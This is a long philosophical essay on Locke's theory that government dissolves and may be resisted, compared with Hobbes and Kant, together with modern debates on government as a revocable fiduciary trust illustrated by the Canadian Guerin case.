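Hobbes said that people without a sovereign are only a crowd of individuals, who cannot act as one body or hold a ruler to any obligation. Locke avoids this conclusion by separating society from government. In his account, everyone first agrees to form one community, in which the majority can act for the whole, and the community then sets up a legislature. Foreign conquest usually destroys both society and government, but in chapter 19 of the *Second Treatise* Locke argues that a government can also dissolve from within, in which case the community survives and is free to create a new government.

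He imagines a constitution much like England's, with a hereditary ruler who holds the executive power and summons the legislature, a hereditary nobility, and an elected assembly. The ruler dissolves this government if he

- puts his own will in place of the laws;
- stops the legislature from meeting when it should, or from debating freely;
- changes the voters or the method of election without the people's consent;
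- hands the people over to a foreign power;
- or abandons his office, so that nobody enforces the laws.

Locke blames the ruler for most of this because the ruler controls the soldiers, the money and the jobs, and can call anyone who opposes him a rebel. A more general cause of dissolution applies to the legislature as well as the ruler. Both hold their power on trust and forfeit it if they try to seize the people's lives, liberties or estates. A ruler also breaks his trust by bribing representatives, or by using threats and promises to decide in advance whom the voters will choose. Readers in 1689 could easily match much of this to what the Stuart kings had done.

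Locke does not separate society from government as clearly as his argument requires. He writes that a society's unity consists in "having one will", and that the legislature declares that will. When a ruler abandons his office, the people become "a confused multitude, without order or connexion", which sounds much like Hobbes's crowd. Yet a few lines later Locke says the same people are at liberty to set up a new legislature. They may be able to do so if they have habits of cooperation and some way of meeting. But that depends on the particular society, and Locke treats their ability to act together as though it followed from the original agreement.

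Locke also insists that people need not wait until the old government has gone. Telling them to wait is to "bid them first be slaves, and then to take care of their liberty". People can never be safe from tyranny if they cannot escape it until they are completely under it, so they have a right not only to get out of it but also "to prevent it". Locke therefore lets subjects take up arms in advance because of where the government is heading. Hobbes would not have allowed this, though he lets a subject struggle when armed men come for him.

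Acting early is risky because people have to judge a ruler's intentions before he has carried them out. In his chapter on tyranny, Locke compares them to passengers on a ship. Crosswinds, leaks and lack of provisions may force the captain to turn aside for a while, but if he always returns to a course for Algiers, where they could expect to be enslaved, they will conclude that he is taking them there. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a government's course is much easier to misread than a ship's, which passengers can check with a compass.

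Locke guards against mistaken resistance mainly by refusing to excuse it. Essential Scholars (2022) stress that he allows force only against force that really is unjust and unlawful. Subjects who resist a wrong they have only imagined therefore act unlawfully themselves. This gives honest people good reason to check their judgement first, but it will not restrain anyone who is sincerely convinced and wrong.

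A second protection is the rule that nobody may use force while the law can still provide a remedy. Locke compares two robbers. One draws a sword on the highway and demands a traveller's purse, which holds less than twelve pence. The other is holding £100 for the traveller while he dismounts, then draws a sword to keep it. The traveller may kill the first robber, because if the robber killed him, no court could restore his life. He may not even hurt the second, who has taken far more, because he can sue for the money. By the same reasoning, a subject may resist an officer who breaks into his house with a warrant that is valid only in the street, and this resistance need not threaten the king or his government.

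### The appeal to heaven

Charles and Bradshaw had each claimed the right to say who was the final judge. Locke asks "Who shall be judge" whether a ruler has broken his trust, and answers, "The people shall be judge". He reasons that someone who appoints a deputy must be able to decide whether the deputy has done his job. If the dispute is between the ruler and some of the people, the proper umpire is the whole body of the people. If the ruler refuses that umpire, nobody on earth can settle the matter, and the injured party may make what Locke calls an *appeal to heaven*.

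The phrase comes from the biblical story of Jephthah, who asked God to judge between Israel and the Ammonites and then led out his army. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Political Philosophy* explains that people who make this appeal go to war and leave God to decide which side is right. This is correct, though it could suggest trial by combat, in which victory shows which side was right. Locke cannot have meant that, because he says that people who lose a just war may "repeat their appeal" until they recover their rights. God's verdict comes at the last judgement, where everyone who started a war will have to answer for it.

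Locke thus agrees with Hobbes that there is no judge over the ruler, but draws the opposite conclusion. Hobbes thought that without a judge the ruler's own decision has to stand. Locke thought it left ruler and people as equals, each of whom must decide for himself whether the other has made war on him. Locke can also answer Hobbes's warning that a judge set over the sovereign is simply a new sovereign, because he does not make the people a court. He says they have no power under the constitution to "give effective sentence" against their rulers, and that their supreme power "can never take place till the government be dissolved". While the government keeps its trust, the legislature is supreme and the people must obey it.

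Locke's answer removes the regress of judges, but only by accepting that some disputes will end in war. Hobbes would have said that he had warned of this. Whether he was right depends on how often such disputes arise.

Locke also denies that winning a war gives anyone a right to rule. In his chapter on conquest, he argues that a robber who breaks into a house and forces the owner at dagger point to sign over his estate gets no title to it, and neither does an unjust conqueror who forces people to submit. "Great robbers punish little ones", Locke says, but escape punishment themselves because they are too strong for the courts. He adds that a promise made under such force does not bind. Someone who takes a man's horse by force must give it back, and in the same way someone who forces a promise from him must release him from it, or he may release himself.

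Hobbes allowed a royalist to submit honestly to the republic that had beaten him. By Locke's rule, the royalist's pledge would bind him only if the republic had been entitled to demand it. Locke is surely right that a promise forced from someone by a robber doesn't bind, but his rule makes wars harder to end. The right to resist even passes to later generations. He thinks the Greeks, whose ancestors the Turks had conquered long before, may throw off Turkish rule "whenever they have a power to do it". In his view only free consent can make a conqueror's government lawful, and many governments began in conquest.

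Locke expects the objection that allowing appeals to heaven would cause "endless trouble". He replies that it would cause no more trouble than courts do by being open to everyone who has a complaint. But a court punishes people who bring false complaints, while a defeated country that appeals to heaven may lose thousands of its people before heaven punishes anyone. Locke adds that whoever appeals to heaven must be sure that his right is "worth the trouble and cost of the appeal". Being in the right is therefore not always enough for Locke, and he says that a victim with no means of redress has only patience left.

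### Whether the doctrine causes rebellion

At the end of the *Second Treatise*, Locke considers the objection that a government cannot last if the people may replace it, because they are ignorant and always discontented. He gives several replies, some better than others.

Locke says that people do not easily leave their old forms of government, even when everyone can see the faults, and that England had come back to King, Lords and Commons after all its revolutions. This is true, and Locke had lived through the best example, the restoration of the monarchy in 1660. But he passes over what happened in between as "some interval of fruitless attempts", though it included the civil wars that made Hobbes write *Leviathan*. Even if a country always returns to its old constitution, a great many people may die before it does.

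Locke next replies that his doctrine makes no difference to how often people rebel. Even if rulers call themselves "sons of Jupiter", a people who suffer enough will rise when they get the chance. But they put up with "great mistakes" and many bad laws, and rise only when "a long train of abuses" shows them where the government is going. Both claims probably contain a good deal of truth. Yet in his preface Locke complains that the preachers of Filmer's doctrine had "dangerously misled" people, and it is hard to see why that was dangerous if doctrines don't affect whether people resist.

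Locke's most interesting reply is that a right of resistance is "the best fence against rebellion". He takes the word literally, from the Latin *rebellare*, to bring back war. Laws keep war out of a society, so whoever breaks them by force is the real rebel. Rulers are the most tempted to do this because they have force at their disposal and flatterers around them, so they most need to hear that it is dangerous to break the laws. The etymology settles nothing, since calling the king a rebel does not stop a war. The point about deterrence is much better, because a ruler who expects resistance has a reason to behave well that Hobbes's sovereign lacks, and subjects may be safer without ever having to fight.

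Deterrence fails if the ruler thinks he can crush any rising, and it can backfire if he grows frightened and strikes first. Hobbes said that rebels who all expect to die will fight on together. A ruler who expects no mercy from his subjects has the same reason to keep fighting.

Locke also denies that resisters are to blame for the violence. He argues that honest men may fight robbers and pirates even if this leads to bloodshed, and that the robbers are at fault. He compares peace kept by always submitting to the peace of Polyphemus's den, the cave where a one-eyed giant had trapped Ulysses and was eating his companions. Locke imagines Ulysses telling the others to submit quietly because peace is so important to mankind. This is a fair criticism of those who preach obedience, but Hobbes would have excused Ulysses's men, since he let anyone resist death. Locke's argument also addresses only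 who is to blame for a war, and not how many people it will kill, most of whom will be neither tyrants nor resisters.

Locke rightly leaves it to "impartial history" whether disorder has more often begun with unruly subjects or with oppressive rulers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Hobbes's kind of objection the Undue Risk Argument, which holds that the danger of violent anarchy after a revolution outweighs any reason for having one. Its entry on revolution does not conclude that either man was right in general, but distinguishes two kinds of setting. In a *Lockean* setting, revolutionaries have formal or informal institutions through which they can recruit and organise enough people, while in a *Hobbesian* setting they have no such institutions.

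The American revolutionaries had colonial legislatures, where they had learned to organise and lead. In the early stages of the Russian Revolution, small groups such as mutinous soldiers and striking workers acted on their own, and the factions fought one another. Resistance can also become organised over time, as it did in the Iranian Revolution, which began with uncoordinated student protests. After some students died, Ayatollah Khomeini used a network of religious institutions to turn the protests into a mass movement.

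The distinction improves on both philosophers, but it is more useful for predicting anarchy than bloodshed. Charles I's opponents had in Parliament the kind of institution that marks a Lockean setting, and they used it to raise armies and fight him for years. The distinction does strengthen Locke's case for acting early. Tyrants tend to destroy the assemblies and associations through which people could organise against them, so people who wait may find themselves in a Hobbesian setting.

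### Majorities and minorities

Part of Locke's reassurance is that the people will not rise over the oppression of "here and there an unfortunate man". He says that if the rest of the people do not feel concerned, one or a few victims can no more overturn a settled government than "a raving madman" can, though this offers the victims no comfort.

On the usual reading, Locke goes further and denies a minority the right to revolt unless most of their fellow citizens agree that the government has become a tyranny. Sreenivasan, in *Rights and Revolution* (2024), reconstructs the reasoning. People who join a political society give up to it their natural power to judge and punish wrongs. They cannot take that power back, and the society makes its decisions by majority. Judging that the government is a tyranny requires using that power, so the judgement now belongs to the majority.

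Locke is unclear about whether individuals may resist or only the majority. In section 168 he gives the liberty to appeal to heaven to "the body of the people, or any single man", but adds that this causes no disorder because it "operates not" until the majority feel the harm. Sreenivasan treats the mention of a single man as a slip. But in section 208 Locke again says that a few private men "have a right to defend themselves" and to recover by force what unlawful force has taken from them. He predicts only that they will not try it when they are sure to die. It seems simpler to suppose that he lets individuals resist unlawful force but lets only the majority replace the government. Suárez had made a similar distinction. Sreenivasan's reading is still sound on revolution, since Locke ends the book by saying that the power individuals gave to society can never return to them while the society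 lasts.

Renzo reaches much the same result in *Revolution and Intervention* (2020), which discusses "ordinary oppression", meaning serious oppression that falls short of atrocities such as genocide. His example is Egypt after the 2013 military coup, when the government imprisoned tens of thousands of people, often without charge or trial, and courts sentenced hundreds to death after mass trials. He thinks Egyptians might be entitled to rebel, but a foreign state could not simply invade to free them, because the right of self-determination belongs to the people, who do not lose it when their government loses its legitimacy. Renzo applies this to rebels at home as well. Most revolutions begin with a small vanguard, and in a passage that Sreenivasan quotes, he says this group must seek the consent of the rest of the community or, where that is impossible, act only if it can reasonably presume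 their consent.

Sreenivasan argues that a minority can be free to revolt even if the majority disagrees. He distinguishes a *liberty to revolt* from a *permission to revolt*, which people conflate when they call a revolution justified. Citizens normally have a duty not to overthrow a legitimate government. When the government loses its legitimacy, that duty lapses and they have the liberty to revolt. Permission also depends on everything else that matters morally, including how many people would die, the alternatives, and the chance of success. A single citizen under a tyranny can therefore have the liberty to revolt but lack permission because he has no hope of winning.

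To isolate the disagreement, Sreenivasan assumes that everyone accepts the same definition of tyranny, and that the minority sincerely and correctly believes the government fits it while the majority mistakenly believes it does not. The minority would still be bound to the government if a majority's decisions always carried moral weight, but he argues that they do so only under certain conditions.

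Some of these conditions concern who takes part. Women have no good reason to accept a decision made by male voters who excluded them, and enslaved people have no good reason to accept one made by free citizens. Even if most of the men deny that their government is a tyranny, disenfranchised women remain at liberty to revolt. Other conditions concern how people reach the decision. A majority needs considerable moral authority to tell the victims of a real tyranny that they must leave it in place, and it can hardly have that authority if it is badly informed. In practice, people cannot be well informed without freedom of speech, of the press and of association. Sreenivasan concludes that where a government has suppressed these freedoms, the majority's opinion binds nobody and any minority may have the liberty to revolt.

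This argument is strong and reaches further than its modest presentation suggests. Sreenivasan grants that a majority may sometimes have a veto when all the conditions hold. But few tyrants would leave speech, the press, association and the vote alone, so the veto would fail in nearly every case where anyone might want it. In Locke's own England most adults could not vote, so under these conditions no majority of voters could have bound them.

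Renzo's position is more flexible than the comparison with Locke suggests, because it lets a vanguard presume the people's consent when it cannot ask for it. This is useful under a dictatorship, where nobody can hold an honest vote on the dictator. It is also easy to abuse, since nearly every revolutionary group presumes that the people are on its side. Sreenivasan's rule at least does not require rebels to claim support they may not have.

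The people who disagree with the rebels still matter, because they too will have to live through the war. Even an ill-informed person's objection to having a battle in his street deserves some weight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Parry argues that rebels may count a revolution's benefit to others only if those people consent to the use of force on their behalf. If he is right, an unwilling majority makes it much harder to show that a revolution is worth the harm it causes. Even if the majority has no power to take away the minority's liberty to revolt, its unwillingness may be a large part of the reason why the minority lacks permission.

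Sreenivasan restores the majority's veto when a minority can win only with the help of a foreign army. The foreigners then need permission too, and under ordinary oppression they cannot have it against the majority's wishes. The revolution that Locke defended relied on a Dutch army, so it mattered a good deal whether he was right to tell his readers that William had the people's consent.

A liberty to overthrow one government does not include a right to become the next one. Charles's complaint that nobody had consulted the people still counts against the men who went on to govern in the people's name. Locke holds that whoever takes power outside the law has no title to it until the people "are both at liberty to consent, and have actually consented".

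## Government as a trust that can be revoked

In section 149 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke calls the legislature's power "only a fiduciary power to act for certain ends". A *fiduciary* holds power over another person's interests and must use it for that person's benefit. A trustee is the most familiar example in English law.

Suppose Margaret rents out a house and wants the rent to pay for the schooling of her six-year-old grandson, Daniel. She transfers the house to a neighbour, Ruth, on terms that Ruth will spend the rent on Daniel's education and give him the house when he turns twenty-one. Lawyers call Margaret the settlor, Ruth the trustee and Daniel the beneficiary. Ruth is now the legal owner, so she can sign leases and sue tenants. But she must follow Margaret's terms, take reasonable care, keep accounts and stay loyal to Daniel. She may not let the house cheaply to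 her own brother. She also may not buy it herself without permission, even at a fair price, because she would be both buyer and seller.

If Ruth keeps the rent, an adult can sue her on Daniel's behalf. A court can make her hand over her profits and repay what he has lost. If leaving her in charge would endanger his interests, the court can also remove her and transfer the house to a new trustee on the same terms. Margaret cannot normally dismiss Ruth herself unless she kept that power when she set up the trust. Bray and Miller (2020), in *Against Fiduciary Constitutionalism*, explain that courts are central to enforcing trusts, partly because cheated beneficiaries often cannot help themselves.

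### Locke's version

For Locke, the people are both the settlor and the beneficiary of the trust. The legislature and the king are the trustees, and they hold the power to make and enforce laws. Under sections 221 and 222, a "breach of trust" returns that power to the people.

The idea of government as a trust answers two of Hobbes's arguments. One is that a sovereign who has made no covenant with his subjects has none to break. Ruth has made no agreement with Daniel, who may not even know that the trust exists, but she still owes him duties because she accepted control of property meant for his benefit. Locke can therefore grant that a ruler promised his subjects nothing and still hold that the ruler has wronged them.

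Hobbes also said that subjects authorise whatever their sovereign does, so that the sovereign's acts count as their own. The law treats people in roughly this way when they appoint an agent, whose authorised acts bind them. A trustee, however, acts in her own name. If she evicts a tenant illegally, nobody thinks the beneficiary did it. If King David was a trustee, having Uriah killed was David's act and not Uriah's. Hobbes wrote in chapter 30 of *Leviathan* that people had "trusted" the sovereign with power for their safety, but he held the sovereign accountable for it only to God.

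A trust also restricts a ruler more than a contract between equals would. Each party to an ordinary contract may pursue his own interests and do whatever the terms leave open. If a king had contracted to summon a parliament every three years, and the contract did not mention bribes, he could summon it and then bribe its members. A trustee could not, because she may use her powers only for the beneficiary. Locke relies on this when he condemns a king for buying representatives with money and offices he lawfully controls.

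The prosecutor's charge that Charles I had betrayed a trust was a better basis for the case than Bradshaw's talk of a bargain, because Charles always maintained that Parliament had wronged him first. A party to a contract can often stop performing once the other side has broken it, but a trustee cannot keep the rent even if the beneficiary has behaved badly.

### Where the comparison fails

Margaret, the settlor, and Daniel, the beneficiary, are different people, and a court can learn from her written terms what Ruth must do for him. When the people are both settlor and beneficiary, there may be no written terms, and the people can change their minds. English law lets adult beneficiaries who are together entitled to all the property end a trust whenever they all agree, even if the trustee has done nothing wrong. Under that rule, the people could dismiss a good government if they all agreed,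 but a single supporter could stop them from dismissing a tyrant. Locke accepts neither result. He lets a majority act for the whole, but only after a breach, since in section 243 he says that power can "never revert to the people whilst that government lasts".

Locke also mixes two legal relationships, trust and agency. In section 240 he argues that the people should judge because a ruler is a "trustee or deputy", whom the person who appointed him may discard. That is true of a deputy. If Margaret had hired a letting agent, she could have dismissed him whenever she liked. But a settlor who has given her property away normally has no such power over the trustee. Locke takes the ruler's duties and the rule that removal requires a breach from the law of trusts, but he takes the people's power to remove the ruler from the law of agency. The mixture is coherent, but he cannot derive all of it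 from the idea of a trust.

The biggest difference is that no court stands above the state, which is why Locke ends with the appeal to heaven. Bray and Miller note that for Locke the people enforce the trust through elections or, in the extreme case, by rebellion. They conclude that he was using a metaphor, and that such language offers "moral guidance and political wisdom" rather than duties a court could enforce. They are right that Locke did not mean subjects could sue the king, but he meant more than guidance. One of their comparisons is to a shepherd, but a bad shepherd is still the shepherd, while Locke's bad ruler has lost his authority and his subjects no longer have to obey him.

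### Guerin v. The Queen

Courts have sometimes enforced a fiduciary duty against a government, though in much narrower circumstances than Locke had in mind. The best-known example is *Guerin v. The Queen*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 1984. The Musqueam Indian Band, a First Nation, had a reserve in Vancouver that included valuable undeveloped land. Under Canadian law, the band could not lease the land to outsiders without first surrendering it to the Crown (the federal government), which would arrange the lease on the band's behalf.

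In October 1957 the band voted to surrender 162 acres, which officials proposed to lease to a golf club. The surrender document, summarised in the Federal Court of Canada's *Guerin v. The Queen* (1981), gave the land to the Crown in trust, to lease to anyone and on any terms the government thought appropriate. It did not mention the golf club, and officials had discussed the club's terms with the band only orally.

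The band's members understood that the club would pay $29,000 a year for the first fifteen years, and they expected ten-year periods after that, with no ceiling on rent increases. In January 1958 the government signed a 75-year lease with rent reviews every fifteen years. The first increase could not exceed 15 per cent, or $4,350 a year. Later rents would depend on what the land would fetch as a golf course if nobody had cleared or improved it. The club could remove its buildings. It could also end the lease after any fifteen-year period, but the Crown could not. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Guerin Case*, the band did not learn the terms until 1970.

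The trial judge awarded the band $10 million in 1981. He found that the club would never have accepted the terms the band expected, and that the band would then have refused to surrender the land for golf and eventually leased it for housing. The damages were his estimate of what that lost opportunity was worth.

The following year, the Federal Court of Appeal overturned this decision in *The Queen v. Guerin* (1982). It held that the Crown had at most a "political trust", which courts could not enforce. That idea came from an English case of 1882. Bray and Miller explain that Lord Selborne distinguished ordinary trusts in that case from trusts in a "higher sense", meaning the public responsibilities of the Crown and its officers. The word "higher" is misleading, because the people who rely on such a trust have less protection than Daniel has.

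The Supreme Court restored the $10 million. All eight judges who took part agreed that the Crown owed the band an enforceable duty, but they gave three explanations. Darlene Johnston, in the *Ottawa Law Review*, thought this made the decision's significance hard to assess. Justice Estey treated the Crown as the band's agent. Justice Wilson found an express trust, created by the surrender. Justice Dickson, writing for four of the eight, found a fiduciary duty that was not strictly a trust. He reasoned that the band's interest in the land was older than the Crown's claim to it, and that the band could deal with outsiders only through the Crown. The law had therefore given the Crown discretion over something that belonged to the band, and courts can supervise that kind of discretion. When the golf club refused the terms that officials had discussed with the band, the government should have gone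 back and asked the band what it wanted to do.

Dickson's reasoning shows that a court can hold a government to a fiduciary duty without becoming the new sovereign that Hobbes would have predicted. The Crown lost, and Canada carried on as before. Later courts have developed the duty. In *Southwind v. Canada* (2021), about reserve land that a hydroelectric project had flooded, the Supreme Court said the Crown owed "[l]oyalty, good faith, full disclosure" (quoted in the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Equitable Compensation for a Breach of the Crown's Fiduciary Duty*, 2021). When a First Nation surrenders land, the Crown must also protect the First Nation against bad bargains.

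*Guerin* supports Locke's idea of government as a trust less than it seems to. Dickson compared the Crown's duty to one in private law because it concerned a particular piece of land and a particular group of people. He said that governments do not normally owe fiduciary duties when they legislate or administer, and those activities make up most of what Locke meant by government.

The remedy was also limited. A private trustee who behaved as the Crown did might have lost her position, but the court made the Crown pay and left it in charge. The band went back to the Federal Court of Canada to have the surrender and the lease declared void or cancelled, but the lease survived and the golf club kept the land. Other claimants got nothing. In 1985 the Federal Court of Appeal dismissed a claim about reserve land that the government had taken for an airport. One judge thought the duty in *Guerin*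 applied, but the claim had come too late.

### Duties without consent

The Crown owed the Musqueam a duty because it controlled their land, and they did not have to prove that they had ever agreed to let it govern them. The law professors Evan Fox-Decent and Evan Criddle have built a theory of the whole state on a similar idea. Fox-Decent set out the theory in *Sovereignty's Promise* (2011), and the two developed it together in *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016).

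Criddle and Fox-Decent argue that a fiduciary relationship exists when the law entrusts one party with discretionary power over another's legal or practical interests. Their main example is a parent. Children do not choose to be born or who their parents are, yet parents have power over them and must use it for their good. A state likewise makes and enforces laws for everyone in its territory, whether or not they agreed. Following Kant, Criddle and Fox-Decent hold that nobody may treat another person as a mere means or subject him to arbitrary power. A state can therefore have rightful authority over people only if it owes them security and respect for their equal freedom. They derive human rights from this duty, including the right not to be tortured.

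Seth Davis, a law professor and the theory's most persistent critic, explains its appeal in *The Private Law State* (2018). Few people have meaningfully consented to their government, and a theory based on trust does not require their consent. This is an advantage over Locke's theory, which requires it.

It is less clear whether the people can revoke this kind of trust. In Locke's theory, power returns to the people because they gave it, so it cannot return to them if they never gave it. Criddle and Fox-Decent hold that a state's duties are part of what makes it sovereign, so a government that massacres its subjects has no authority to do so. It seems to follow that a government can behave badly enough to lose its claim to obedience, and its subjects would then have what Sreenivasan calls a liberty to revolt. But a parent who mistreats a child once does not automatically lose custody, and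 the theory needs a way to distinguish abuse that ends a state's authority altogether from abuse that only makes particular acts unlawful.

An account of government as a revocable trust must also specify who may revoke it. When parents abuse a child, a court takes the child away and appoints a guardian; the child does not make that decision. On Davis's reading, international law entrusts states with their authority by recognising them as sovereign, which suggests that other states would have to withdraw it. But other states have their own interests, and withdrawing recognition would not in itself free anyone. The people are a better choice because adults, unlike small children, can judge how others treat them and can govern themselves. This is an argument for self-government, however, and Davis observes that Criddle and Fox-Decent set questions of democracy aside. Their theory allows for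 revocation, but they need something like Locke's view of the people to explain who may carry it out.

The omission matters in practice because rulers have often claimed to be trustees for people who never asked for one. Davis points out that colonial powers took control of Indigenous lands as self-described trustees with a mission to civilise the inhabitants, then used that position to deny them property rights and self-government. In his view, courts that used the same principle to protect Indigenous peoples did so gradually and never questioned the colonial state's sovereignty. *Guerin* fits this description well. The band won because only the Crown could deal with its land, and the judges left that rule in place. Criddle and Fox-Decent could rightly reply that the colonial powers betrayed their trust, but people who never wanted a trustee are still in a weak position if they can only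 ask for a better one.

Leib and Galoob, two other law professors, object that fiduciary duties concern how people deliberate and why they act, while much of public law concerns only what they do. A government that refrains from torture because it fears sanctions has obeyed the ban, but a friend who is loyal only out of fear is not really loyal. Criddle and Fox-Decent (2016) replied in *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory*. The objection does not seem very damaging, because private law often ignores motives too. A trustee who secretly buys the trust's house has broken her duty even if she meant to help the beneficiary.

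### Whether the duty means anything in practice

Unlike Ruth, who has one beneficiary, a government has millions, and they want different things. In *The False Promise of Fiduciary Government* (2014), Davis argues that politicians serve no distinct class of people and have no single goal against which a court could measure their loyalty. In his later article he asks, "For whom is a congressional representative a fiduciary?" The beneficiary could be the people who voted for her, everyone in her district, or the whole country.

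The United States Supreme Court relied on a similar point in a 2011 case. The Jicarilla Apache Nation had sued the federal government for mismanaging funds it held in trust for the tribe. The Nation asked to see the legal advice officials had received about the funds, which a private trustee might have had to disclose. The Court refused, partly because the government has to represent many competing public interests.

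Private trustees can have several beneficiaries too. A trust may pay its income to a widow for life and then pass the capital to her children, so she wants high returns now and they want the capital kept safe. The trustee has to be fair to both. Davis accepts that loyalty to a divided group amounts to a duty of due regard for each person's interests, but such a vague duty does not settle whether a government should raise taxes or build a road.

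Locke asks only whether rulers have turned their power against the people they were meant to protect. A judge can recognise theft without knowing what the best investment policy would be. American criminal law bears this out. Davis describes how prosecutors used a statute against depriving the public of "honest services" to charge officials with increasingly abstract kinds of disloyalty. A federal appeals court held that a governor of Maryland could be guilty, even without proof of a bribe, because he had promoted laws that helped his friends in the racetrack business. Critics complained that nobody could tell where ordinary politics ended and crime began, and in 2010 the Supreme Court limited the statute to bribes and kickbacks. The decision supports Davis's doubts about broad duties, but it also shows that the central cases are clear enough to enforce.

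Bray and Miller object on historical grounds to American lawyers who claim that the Constitution is a fiduciary document and that judges may enforce it as one. They argue that in 1789 there was no general "fiduciary law" for the founders to draw on, only separate rules for trustees, agents and others, with different duties and remedies. They also show that much of the supposed ancient history rests on one scholar, Robert Natelson, whom later writers cite for the claim that Plato regarded rulers as fiduciaries. Plato's word for a guardian, *phylax*, was an ordinary word for a guard or sentry. Cicero did liken governing to looking after a ward, but only as an analogy.

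This part of their case is convincing. There is better evidence from seventeenth-century England that public office was seen as a trust. *Fiduciary Law and the Law of Public Office* (Leib and Kent 2021) traces arguments about kingship and public office from before the civil wars through the republic and the Restoration. Charles I's judges put him to death for betraying a trust, but the judgment of one revolutionary court does not show that the American founders gave judges power to enforce such a trust. None of this affects the arguments of Locke or of Criddle and Fox-Decent, which concern what governments owe people and do not depend on what anyone intended in 1789. Bray and Miller themselves say that officials have a moral duty to serve the people.

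Bray and Miller's most serious objection concerns enforcement. Anyone who says that a government has a fiduciary duty in law should be able to say who can sue, in which court and for what. They find that the American scholars mostly put these questions off. Remedies depend on the kind of fiduciary. A court may make a trustee surrender her profits, for example, while people who employ an agent rely more on dismissing him. If nobody can name the remedy, they argue, there is reason to doubt that the legal relationship exists.

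*Guerin* shows that courts can sometimes answer these questions, but the case had an identifiable group of victims, a definite loss and a government willing to pay. A court cannot make a comparable order against a government that is taking away everyone's liberty, and it depends on that government's officials to carry out its orders. Paul Finn, the Australian judge and scholar who did much to revive the idea of public office as a trust, wanted it enforced through elections, auditors, ombudsmen and stronger legislatures rather than by courts in this way.

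Elections are the most important of these, because they let people remove their rulers without first proving a breach. Locke allowed for this in section 243, which says that if the people give their legislature power only for a limited time, that power returns to them when the time is up. Voters can dismiss a government as Margaret could dismiss a letting agent, for a bad reason or for no reason, and nobody has to fight. But a government that means to keep power can postpone or rig an election, so this remedy is least likely to be available to the people who most need one.

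## Kant's argument against a right of revolution and the German constitution that grants one

Locke thought people could fight a government that rigged their elections to stay in power. Immanuel Kant also believed that people have rights no ruler may take from them, but he thought they must obey even a ruler who violated those rights. He argued this in *Theory and Practice* in 1793, the year France beheaded Louis XVI, and again in 1797 in the *Doctrine of Right*, which W. Hastie translated as *The Philosophy of Law*.

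### Why rebels have no right on their side

For Kant, justice concerns freedom rather than happiness. Each person may claim as much freedom as is compatible with the same freedom for everyone else under general laws. Because people disagree about what makes them happy, Kant calls it "the greatest conceivable despotism" when a ruler treats his subjects as children and imposes his own idea of happiness on them, even if he means well.

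Suppose two farmers dispute a strip of land. If the stronger one fences it off, the other has to live by his neighbour's opinion of what is just, even if that opinion is correct. Locke worried that people judge their own cases badly, but Kant thought that even two farmers of perfect goodwill would have this problem, because neither has authority to bind the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, in Kant's view, only an "omnilateral" will, which represents everyone and is not a party to the dispute, can rightly enforce people's claims. Kant identified this will with the state.

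Kant treats the social contract as a test for laws, not as an agreement that anybody actually signed. Lawmakers may make only laws that a whole people could agree to. A law that creates a hereditary ruling class fails this test. A heavy war tax passes even if the taxpayers think the war unnecessary, but if it burdens some landowners and exempts others, it fails and the people may protest. Rulers can therefore wrong their subjects, and Kant calls Hobbes's denial of this "quite terrifying".

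But Kant gives subjects no right to use force. If they call the ruler a tyrant, the ruler can reply that their disobedience made him severe, and Kant asks "who is to decide?" Like Hobbes, he thinks that nobody can stand above them both as judge. He also thinks that a people has a common will only through its state. If it destroys the state, it can act only as factions, each of which wrongs the others by trying to force a constitution on them. Kant therefore rejects Locke's claim that the community survives when its government dissolves. He also argues that if everyone followed the rule that subjects may resist when they think themselves wronged, nobody's rights would be secure. He concludes in the *Doctrine of Right* that a people has "a duty to put up with" even an "unbearable abuse of supreme authority".

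The point about factions is a good one, because rebels who are right about the tyrant still impose their new government on neighbours who never asked for it. But a tyrant also imposes a private will, and Kant says that a ruler's will commands his subjects "only in so far as he represents the general will". His answer has to be that a bad king still holds a public office, and no subject holds an office that entitles him to correct the king. This answer is consistent, but it works only while the public office still exists.

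Kant thought that no constitution could grant a right of rebellion without contradicting itself. It would have to set up a "second head of state" to protect the people against the first, and then a third to settle disputes between them. He noticed that the British, who were proud of the 1688 settlement, had no law on what the people could do if a king broke it. Their leaders had pretended that James II abdicated, because claiming a right to depose him would have made the constitution self-contradictory.

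Kant still allows subjects to complain in print. He calls "freedom of the pen" the only safeguard of the people's rights, and assumes that a ruler who learns of an injustice will want to correct it. This safeguard is of little use against a ruler who knowingly acts unjustly. In 1794 the king of Prussia reprimanded Kant for his writings on religion, and Kant promised to publish nothing more on the subject.

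### Louis XVI and the French Revolution

In a long footnote to the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant describes the horror people feel at the fate of Charles I or Louis XVI. The formal execution appals him more than the killing itself. An assassin, who may kill because he fears the king's revenge, breaks a law he still acknowledges, whereas a court that sentences its sovereign turns the overthrow of law into a legal principle. Kant compares this to a state committing suicide. He allows that people who force a king off his throne might plead necessity, a plea he had rejected in 1793, but he holds that they can never claim a right to punish him.

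If no court can have authority over the sovereign, Bradshaw's court falsely claimed that authority. An assassin makes no such claim, so in that respect the trial was worse than a murder, although most people would prefer a trial. The argument fits Charles better than Louis. In the same book Kant says that Louis made a serious mistake when he left the state's debts to a representative assembly in 1789, because legislative power then passed to the people. On that account the first stage of the French Revolution was not a revolution, and Louis was no longer sovereign during the years that the charges against him mainly covered. Kant forbids punishing a former ruler for what he did as sovereign, but this does not obviously protect Louis from punishment for what he did afterwards.

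Kant also holds that once a revolution has succeeded, subjects must obey the new government, however unlawfully it began. Hobbes gave the same advice because the new government can protect people, whereas Kant argues that people can have enforceable rights only under some public authority, and this is now the one they have. The rule makes counter-revolution as wrong as revolution. It also means that success turns rebels into a government that everyone must obey, although Kant elsewhere criticises people for letting results affect their judgement of what was right. He remarks that if the Swiss, Dutch or British revolutions had failed, readers would regard the execution of their celebrated founders as the just punishment of criminals.

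Kant was nevertheless moved by the response to the French Revolution. In *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798), he wrote that onlookers in other countries felt a sympathy close to enthusiasm, even though expressing it was dangerous. Because they had nothing to gain, he took their sympathy as evidence that human beings have a moral disposition and can make progress. He also wrote that no decent person would choose to repeat the revolution, given the suffering it caused. These views are consistent, because someone can welcome a people's attempt to give itself a just constitution and still condemn the method.

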